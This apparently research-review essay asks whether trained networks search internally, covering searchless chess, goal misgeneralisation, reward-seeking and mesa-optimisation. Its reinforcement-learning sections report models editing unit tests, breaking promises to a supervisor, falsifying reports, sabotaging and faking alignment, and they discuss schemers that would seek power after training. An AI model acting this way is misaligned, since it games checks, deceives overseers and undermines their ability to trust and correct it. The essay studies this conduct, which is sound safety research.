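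The search simulates many lines of play from the current position. Each simulation steps down the tree, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has not yet visited much. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network supplies fresh probabilities and a value, and the program adds that value to the running average for every move on the path. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities π. If it visited three moves 1,200, 300 and 100 times, they could get probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The program samples its move from these probabilities and repeats the process until the game ends with a result z of 1, 0 or −1.

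Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, and the last penalises large parameters. The middle term is lowest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. If the network had given the three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the middle term would be about 0.96, and matching the visit counts would lower it to 0.70. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produces better targets for the next round of training.

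In AlphaGo Zero, the earlier version for Go, much of the benefit of search ended up in the network's parameters. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had the trained network play its most probable move after a single pass, without any search. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. This was close to the 3,144 that AlphaGo Fan scored in the same tournament. AlphaGo Fan was an older program that used tree search and had beaten the European champion. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185, so search at run time still added more than 2,000 points.

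Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) went further and removed search from the chess player altogether in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released in February 2024 as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the estimates from the position and the move.

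The resulting player reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never been played before, and only 1.33% of the 10,000 test puzzles started from a position in the training data. The network solved 95.4% of those puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search.

The rating needs some care. Against other programs on Lichess the same player rated only 2299. Human opponents may resign lost positions that a program would play on, and programs may punish tactical slips more severely. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, because the evidence comes from online blitz and engine pools and nobody has tested them at classical time controls. In Ruoss and colleagues' own tournament, players that used a tree search clearly beat their counterparts that did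 not:

| Network | Rating without tree search | Rating with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy output | 2292 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and the Stockfish that taught it | 2299 | 2711 |

(AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, ran 400 simulations per move.)

The chess player rated 2895 is one of the doubtful cases of search, because at each turn it takes the legal move with the highest learned score. Ruoss and colleagues also used behavioural cloning to train networks to predict Stockfish's chosen move directly from the position, which is a clearer example of a trained response. With 9 million parameters each, the cloned network solved 65.7% of puzzles and the network that scored each move solved 83.3%. Much of the difference seems to come from the training data, because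 each position provided about 30 scored moves to learn from but only one chosen move.

The player's failures are also informative. Stockfish's training scores gave every forced win the same 100%, so the network could not tell a win in three moves from a win in five. With no memory of its earlier moves, it sometimes drifted from one winning plan to another and risked a draw. Ruoss and colleagues patched this by letting Stockfish pick among the top five moves when all of them looked more than 99% certain to win. A program that searched for checkmate would have had less need of the patch, since it could see which line ended sooner. (The patch also means that the player had a little help from search in positions it had already won.)

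Newer networks show the same pattern. Miłosz and colleagues took a Leela network trained to match the visit counts of a tree search and tested it without search. It solved 99.9% of puzzles with a forced checkmate in one move, 77% of those in four and 58% of those in five. Longer puzzles offer more chances for error, but that can't fully explain the drop. To solve a mate in five, the network has to find the first move and then solve a mate in four. If the resulting mate-in-four positions are typical, it misses the first move about a quarter of the time, compared with about 1% for a mate in two. This would be expected if the network relied on stored responses that generalise less well as lines get longer. It would also be expected if the network looked a limited distance ahead internally, and there is some evidence that Leela networks do.

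Learning to imitate a search is also different from learning to play well without one. The visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search further, and such a player reaches positions that rarely arise in the searching program's games. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained the network further on its own searchless games, with a policy-gradient update that discouraged it from abandoning moves it had earlier rated as promising. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength rose slightly at best. The newly solved puzzles were near misses, where the right move had already ranked second or third. None were puzzles where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 0.05. One would expect this from the junction example, because the update credits only the moves it samples.

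A lookup table can guide an agent through a maze without searching, even if search was used to build the table. Someone could run a search at every junction, record the winning turn, and then discard the search program. A chess network can't be a complete table, because there are far too many positions, so it has to generalise. It might have learned to store good responses or to carry out some search of its own, and we can't tell which from its playing strength.

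### The lander that steered by colour

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network that searches internally might competently pursue the wrong objective. Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* argues that a system can fail this way without search. His example is a program that repeatedly checks which of several states the world is in and carries out the fixed action sequence for that state, without ever ranking actions by an internal objective.

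He then imagines training an agent to land a spacecraft in a simple simulator. A patch of ground counts as a landing pad if it lies between two flags, but in training every pad is also painted red. The agent might learn three rules. If red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it swaps those settings, and if red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. These rules would land it on any red pad, but if the real pad were blue and a nearby crater were red, they would guide it skilfully into the crater.

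Barnett points out that the agent located the red ground correctly, and that it could be described as having a different goal just as well as being mistaken about where the pad is. Under either description, a more accurate picture of its surroundings wouldn't fix the problem, because its rules don't use the flags. The lander is a thought experiment with its rules written out, so we know it contains no hidden search. It shows that an agent can competently pursue a wrong target without search, but it can't show how often training produces such agents.

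Barnett thought that agents like this could become capable enough to be dangerous, because the outer loop could call on very powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. A reader objected that finding a route involves search. Barnett accepted that but replied that the search wouldn't be the misaligned part. It would find the fastest route correctly, and the fault would lie in the rule that called for it at the wrong time. The reader, who had thought Barnett meant agents with no search anywhere, withdrew the objection. But an agent with such subroutines does search, so the argument no longer shows that great competence is possible without any search. It shows only that the wrong target may come from a part of the system other than the search.

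Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, generally agreed that powerful agents could be "following heuristics" rather than searching, but noted that the argument had not convinced people with different intuitions. One of them, Hubinger, expected that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimisation, though he was unsure. The chess networks give Shah's view some support, since they play far better than most people without tree search at run time. However, they learned from billions of engine evaluations in a game with fixed rules, and few real tasks offer comparable training data.

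Hubinger also thought that the agent with subroutines fitted his framework, as an optimiser whose objective changes with the situation. Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could invent an objective that this person maximises, but it would only restate the instructions. Hubinger expected that a fixed set of switching rules would be fairly easy to read when inspecting a network, and worried more about objectives that change in a feedback loop with the system's own optimisation. Barnett worried that a tool built to find a search and read off its objective would find nothing in the lander, even though the lander would still fly into the crater.

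## Whether reinforcement learning makes language models pursue reward

The lander in Barnett's thought experiment steers by red ground, which accompanied reward in training. A language model could be guided by something much closer to reward itself. Its training text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning, so it may contain a representation of its grader, the process that scores its outputs. A model is reward-seeking if it chooses outputs because it expects the grader to score them well, even when doing so departs from the task. Researchers disagree about how readily training produces this behaviour.

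### Reward strengthens what came before it

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets plenty of reward and reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly or searching for ways to get it.

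In the policy-gradient update, reward only scales a change to the parameters. Turner imagines someone training an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as a rule that starts a grasping routine when rubbish appears near the centre of the agent's view. The agent may later learn that the button causes these updates. But because training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed, this discovery does not by itself make the agent more likely to press it. Turner accepts that an agent that hit the button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

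Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always goes with reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then pursuing reward, the goal or red things would all score the same. A high score therefore can't show which of these the agent pursues, though this doesn't make reward-seeking unlikely.

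The standard convergence theorems also don't settle whether reinforcement learning makes language models pursue reward. They guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores enough, and a general-purpose agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

Turner also argues that a clever agent that already pursued clean floors would not press the button, because it would foresee that doing so would make it pursue button presses instead and leave the floors dirty. Unlike the rest of the argument, this step assumes something like search, since it applies only to agents that choose actions by predicting their consequences.

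The essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, although Turner expected similar conclusions to hold for many model-based ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly computes which actions will bring the most reward, is an exception. Turner suggested that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is search at run time.

Language models are the hardest case for the argument that reinforcement learning need not make agents pursue reward. In 2022 Turner asked why an agent early in training would connect picking up rubbish with reward, any more than an agent in a blue room would connect it with blue walls. If the connection never influences an action, training can't strengthen it. But a language model learns about graders and rewards from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so some of its early reasoning may already concern what will score well. When that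 reasoning leads to a better score, the update strengthens it along with the answer. Turner conceded in 2025 that the 2022 reply had overlooked this and that the question was empirical.

### Motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to work out which motives training could favour. It treats a system's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions in certain contexts. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. The outcome also depends on an implicit prior, meaning everything else that makes a network more likely to acquire one pattern than another.

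In one example, developers train a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. In the causal graph, the agent's actions affect the test results and the score, which determine the reward. The reward affects how much influence a learned pattern has on the deployed system, and that influence has long-term results. To assess a motive, one finds its target on the graph and asks whether a pattern that competently pursued that target would also gain influence.

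A reward-seeker aims at reward, which comes just before influence on the graph. A schemer aims at something that comes after influence, such as filling the world with paperclips, and earns reward because it has to get through training first. A model with a mixture of context-dependent drives aims at several things that come before reward, perhaps passing tests in one kind of task and satisfying the reward model in another. If the drives have the right balance, this model can also earn the maximum reward.

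Some motives are harder to classify because whether training reinforces them depends on what the system can do. Suppose an agent aims to raise the reward figure stored in a log file. Training will reinforce this motive if the easiest way to raise the figure is to pass the tests. But if the agent can edit the file without affecting the figure used in training, the edit earns it no extra reward in training.

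The motive that developers want may earn less reward than any of these. If one of the tests is wrong, an agent that follows its developers' intentions will write correct code and lose reward, while the other systems will write whatever passes. Developers can counter this by testing models before release, for instance by credibly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, but a system that pursued influence itself would refuse, because accepting might stop the developers from deploying it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several such motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

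The candidates can earn equal reward, so which one training produces depends on the prior. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to store than a long list of drives, and it copes better with new tasks. Habits tied to particular contexts are faster because they skip reasoning about how an action leads to reward. The argument for schemers is that a great many long-term goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training. One reader objected that counting goals is uninformative without an account of which networks training tends to find, which seems right.

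These systems would behave differently after training. A schemer would probably seek lasting power once it had a real opportunity, and a reward-seeker might go on doing whatever the nearest grader rewarded. The behaviour of a mixture of drives would depend on the drives. Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim that any part of a network corresponds to a motive. They note that one could describe any system as a collection of motives, each aimed at exactly the action it takes in one context, much as one can say the bottle cap has a behavioural objective. A "reward-seeker" in this model could therefore work by search or by trained responses.

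Mallen later clarified that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main influence on an AI's motives. It also omits many of the specific ways a motive could form. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and Mallen expects something similar for AI systems once they can work coherently for long periods, share memories and control more of their own learning. Their motives could then change during deployment, after the selection in the graph has finished.

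### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The two-option policy from the junction example gives the simplest case of a trait spreading through training. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about its grader, R₁ its average reward when it does so and R₀ its average reward when it doesn't. An update with step size α then changes the log-odds of the trait, ln[p/(1 − p)], by an average of

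2αp(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

With a step size of 1 and a reward difference of 1, the change is 0.50 when the trait appears half the time and only 0.02 when it appears once in a hundred attempts. A rare trait spreads slowly at first, even if it earns a high reward, because the model seldom samples it.

In real training runs, many traits and environments affect one another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on different models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

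A rough count shows why training in more environments might favour reasoning about the grader over local habits. Suppose a model trains on 12,000 episodes, split evenly among environments. In each environment, it starts with a 30% chance of using a habit that works only there and a 1% chance of working out what the grader rewards. Both earn full reward. With three environments, the model uses each habit about 1,200 times and reasons about the grader about 120 times, so each habit gets far more reinforcement. With 300 environments, it uses each habit only about 12 times but still reasons about the grader about 120 times. The counts are equal at 30 environments. If reasoning about the grader started out ten times rarer, they would be equal at 300.

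*Physics of RL* found a similar trade-off in a mathematical toy model. Enough diversity in training could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start. With initial rarity and training diversity both on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it became dominant and those where it did not was roughly a straight line, as it would be in the count above.

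The count assumes that practice at satisfying one grader carries over fully to every other, and it ignores how the probabilities change during training. If the skill carried over poorly, reasoning about graders would be just another set of narrow habits. But thinking explicitly about reward might help a model discover better strategies, in which case such thinking would spread faster than the count suggests. In 2022, Turner raised the possibility that training on a broad range of tasks would strengthen reward-focused thinking, but pointed out that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks.

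### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that writes good code to help its user and one that writes it to satisfy its grader look the same as long as the grader rewards good code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts about what its grader preferred. None of these texts showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might then have simply imitated that AI.

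Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so a reward-seeking model would have looked loyal to its users.

Changing beliefs about the grader alone wasn't enough either. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Each set of documents therefore set the grader against another party with the opposite preference, and a second set reversed the two. If f is a feature of the code, G the grader and D the other party, the grader gap is

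R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

The first term is how often f appears when the grader prefers it and the other party prefers its opposite. The second is how often f appears when they swap preferences. A positive difference means the model's output follows the grader's preference more than the other party's. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted each rate to log-odds before subtracting, so that features that were already very common or very rare could still show a change.

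They began with three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Covering every pair of these four parties in both directions for each style choice required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python exercises but smaller and less consistent on two of the other tests, one of which used realistic programming tasks.

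They also tried a choice that mattered more. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. In one version of the documents the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other the two swapped. The checkpoints broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
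|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed more when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then mostly kept its word, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

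To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the training hadn't fully overcome this.

They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded any solution the unit tests accepted. Both models had learned to edit the tests, a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For one style feature, the average grader gap was 86 points in the gpt-oss-120b hacker and 33 in the original model. In the pair based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the hacker and 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the coding training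 seems to have made the models respond to graders more generally.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking during ordinary development is more limited, because it comes from a single run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and had warned that a null result might only reflect a poor setup. The Olmo result therefore doesn't rule out reward-seeking in that model, but it is a reason not to assume that the o3 trend holds for all models.

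### What spreads when a model learns to cheat

A model can cheat without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. This could be a narrow habit, like always turning left in a maze. Learning to cheat can also affect a model's behaviour more broadly, as it did in an experiment that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025.

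Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in invented documents or in its prompt, and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, attempt sabotage and fake agreement with its developers' aims in situations unrelated to passing tests. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts fixed its behaviour in chat-like tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model of this kind as an example of motives that depend on context.

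When the researchers' training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour no longer spread to other situations. This technique, called inoculation prompting, changed how the instructions described cheating but kept the reward for it. One plausible explanation is that training strengthened something like "do what the instructions allow" when cheating was presented as acceptable, and "break the rules when it helps" when it was not. That would fit Turner's account, in which reward strengthens the computations behind an action as well as the action itself. Højmark and colleagues describe the technique as a partial remedy, because later work found that it could still lead to undesirable generalisation.

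Neither version of the experiment required search. The same spread of bad behaviour could arise without any comparison of plans if training shifted the model's responses from those typical of an honest assistant to those typical of a rule-breaker.

### Following the grader with or without search

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader or the reward process and its beliefs about that process guide its behaviour. Their experiment can therefore distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that skips difficult tests out of habit. But the experiment is closer to moving the cheese in the T-shaped maze than to putting up the wall, because a network that has learned to produce whatever style it associates with graders would also switch from double to single quotation marks when the documents changed, without predicting the score for either.

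The promise test seems more likely to involve a comparison, since the model has to either break its promise or give up on the task. In one transcript, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it couldn't finish, predicted that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and decided to make the promise and break it. That looks like search in written reasoning. However, Højmark and colleagues picked the transcript as an illustration, and they caution that what a model writes often doesn't neatly match its final action. The invented documents had also described similar dilemmas, so in other runs the model could have recognised the situation and given the rewarded response without comparing options.

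Written reasoning can't account for all of the behaviour. In another set of tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts a checkpoint took such actions without writing about the grader. Those actions might have come from trained responses or from a comparison inside the network, and we can't tell which from the transcripts.

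Højmark and colleagues also report that linear probes on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed that it represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward, and that the difference grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model therefore uses information about the grader, but steering would also affect a trained response that used this information without pursuing reward.

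The promise test would be more informative about search if it included something like the maze's wall. The grader would still reward finishing the task, but the model would also learn that using the forbidden tool corrupts the test files and reduces the score to zero. A model that compared its options by predicted reward should then avoid the tool, whereas one that had only learned to break promises when the grader rewards finished work would keep using it.

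## When training produces a network that searches

Search and trained responses can earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't determine which of them training will produce. The two main arguments for expecting search are that a searching network can handle situations that training never covered, and that a search procedure can be a shorter description of good behaviour than a long list of responses. The main objection to both is that searching uses computation that a network could use to produce better responses.

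### Why variety might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Performing well takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply them at run time by searching for a good action.

Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs completely different behaviour. Training has P bits to spend. It costs f(x) of these to produce a network that can do x bits of search, and the rest goes on tuning, spread evenly over the N situations. Each situation then gets

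(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest. Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f, but if P is 900 and f(x) is x², the best values are as follows:

| Kinds of situation | Bits from tuning | Bits from search | Total | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.5 | 5 | 92.5 | 90 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 15 | 37.5 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

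The more situations a network faces, the less training can tune its response to each one. Search isn't diluted in this way, because the network can apply all of its search to the situation it is in. Search also adapts faster, since the training loop can correct a policy only after it has acted. Search would add nothing in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where a few fixed rules give perfect play.

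Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its weakest assumption is that every situation needs completely different behaviour. Nearly every chess game reaches a new position, so under this assumption tuning should contribute almost nothing. In 2019 they thought that a simple reinforcement-learning network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Ruoss and colleagues have since trained a network on Stockfish's evaluations, and it reached a strong rating without an external tree search. It may do some search internally, but it must also have learned a great deal that carried over from some positions to others. Variety therefore favours search only when the situations have little in common that a trained response could use.

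The same paper suggests that tasks involving people may encourage search. People often plan, so a network that predicts them may have to reason about planning, and it could then use the same reasoning to make its own choices. But a network can also learn to predict the results of planning directly, as the chess network learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations.

### Why a search procedure might be simpler

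Training on even a single maze could lead to search if training favours short descriptions. Suppose the route through a huge maze has 100,000 left-or-right turns. Listing them takes 100,000 bits, whereas a 1,000-byte program that finds routes takes only 8,000 bits and also works in other mazes. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training on one maze might produce a network that can solve any maze, if the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough. When a task has no pattern, such as labelling random noise, no shorter program can replace the list of answers.

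The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect this pressure. If a policy depends on fewer parameters, more parameters can vary without changing what it does, so more networks implement it and training is more likely to find one. In a toy network with 100 on-off settings, a behaviour that fixes ten of them can be implemented in 2^90 ways, about a million times as many as the 2^70 for a behaviour that fixes thirty.

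Wentworth also argues that training should favour search that works for many goals, because solving one problem usually involves solving smaller ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first look for a way to Sacramento. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can plan both routes, so the network doesn't need a separate procedure for each. Useful rules of thumb often work for many goals too. In a maze, the straight-line distance to any destination, ignoring the walls, is a rough guide to which corridor to try first.

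Hubinger and colleagues point out that training also has to be able to reach the search procedure. Gradient descent relies on each small step improving the score, but a partly built search procedure may be useless, for instance if it generates candidate routes but can't yet evaluate them. Training could therefore fail to find a simple and effective search procedure even if one of the possible networks implements it.

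### The cost of searching

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the compression argument. The usual measure of a program's simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, however long it takes to run. Short programs can be very slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

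A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Vendrov imagines a limit of 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for producing a better direct response. Gradient descent tunes the parameters for performance within this limit, and Vendrov doubts that its bias toward short descriptions is strong enough to make up for the computation that search takes up. Rohin Shah has similarly argued that search takes more computation than heuristics do.

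A reader of Vendrov's essay defended the compression argument with Wentworth's reasoning that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible parameters. Vendrov replied that gradient descent tends to find functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions. For instance, the behaviour of a network that consists of a single square grid of numbers generally has no description shorter than the grid itself. The reader agreed that the argument needs further assumptions about how behaviours correspond to parameters. Neither had evidence that search occupies more of parameter space than a collection of heuristics does in a realistic network.

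Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as mazes with random layouts. These offer few shortcuts, so a network may lose little by searching, and a mild preference for simplicity could be enough to make it search. Another is evolution, which was under more pressure to compress because DNA has to specify a brain with far less information than the brain contains. Hubinger and colleagues add that a network is more likely to learn search if it can store intermediate results and continue from them at the next step. This helps explain why researchers have looked for planning in recurrent networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, since these networks carry activations from one step to the next.

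Wentworth and Vendrov also disagreed partly because they meant different things by "search". Vendrov defined it as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Wentworth called this brute force and said general search takes any of a wide range of problems and returns a plan that solves it, often without comparing many complete plans. Vendrov objected that this description would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves simultaneous equations by direct calculation.

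That method can solve a wide range of problems but never compares candidates, so it fails the three-part test for search. Wentworth's argument therefore gives more reason to expect networks that can pursue many goals than networks that compare alternatives. Vendrov's objection applies most strongly to networks that enumerate many complete plans. A network that used good heuristics to pick out three plans and compared only those would still be searching, with little computation. When a commenter proposed this kind of mixture of heuristics and search, Vendrov agreed that networks might already be learning something like it.

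Another way to ask whether search is useful is to look for the smallest device that solves a problem. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimiser. Demski at first agreed that such a circuit would do something closer to memorising the results of a search. But a circuit can run a T-step search using not many more than T gates, whereas a table of answers to every n-bit question needs roughly 2^n entries. For 20-bit questions, the table has about a million entries. A search that takes n³ steps would take 8,000 steps, so it would fit in a much smaller circuit. A search that takes 3^n steps would take about 3.5 billion, so the table would be smaller.

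Demski accepted that the dividing line falls roughly where search time grows exponentially with the length of the question. This makes the conjecture doubtful, although a circuit that exploits patterns in the problem could be smaller than either the search or the table. In any case, engineers choose the size of the network in advance, and gradient descent uses the available capacity; it doesn't minimize the size of the circuit.

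### What capable agents must know about their world

Choosing actions by their predicted consequences requires some kind of world model. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has learned one. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A revised version appeared as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025).

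The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must also satisfy a regret bound, which requires its chance of achieving each goal to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the maximum failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

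If this holds for every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.005, five times P.

An experimenter extracts the model by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time. One goal is to move left first, then push the door on ten separate visits and have it open at most k times. The other is to move right first, then do the same and have it open more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing.

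The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An ideal agent therefore goes right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. The switch shows that the median number of openings is seven, which suggests a probability of about 0.7. More pushes give a finer estimate, but an imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong value of k. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model from the agent's choices, without access to its activations.

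The method fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can know which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely that is, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its policy. For agents with longer goals, the method seems to work even when they break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents mastered deeper goals.

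Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A lookup table built by a planner, like the maze table described earlier, would pass the door test too. If it covered every goal and history, an experimenter could recover 0.7 from its choices, although the table never predicts whether the door will open.

The experimenter makes the estimate by comparing the agent's choices across many goals. The information in a real network may therefore be spread across its parameters in a form that the network does not use as a model when making any single decision.

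In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything, if δ is below one half. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't randomise, choices between two sequences of sub-goals are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

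The extension to partial observation gives another reason not to infer search. In these tests, an optimal agent can wander at random after its first move, because it will eventually reach the door and there is no penalty for taking a long time. It has to judge which of two outcomes is more likely, but it doesn't need to plan a route. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if goals included a time penalty.

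### Networks trained to search a graph

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested directly whether training can produce search. They used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The input lists one-way connections between numbered points, followed by a start and a goal, and the network has to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. In one example, the start is 8, the goal is 6, and the connections run from 4 to 1, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, 8 to 4 and 2 to 3. The network could go from 8 to either 3 or 4, but only 3 leads to 6.

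The researchers use "lookahead" to mean the number of steps the network must search ahead, which is 2 in this example. They also turned the connections into sentences of the form "if Alex is this, then Alex is that", so that finding a route meant finding a proof. Training went much the same way in this version.

The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Most random graphs need a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and a network trained on them was right 93% of the time at a lookahead of 4 but only 26% at 5. Saparov and colleagues then built graphs that had no useful shortcuts and in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer network was almost always right. Another network, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, scored 96% at 14 but 49% at 20. These results fit Vendrov's exception for domains with few shortcuts, since the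 network learned a general method once the researchers removed the shortcuts.

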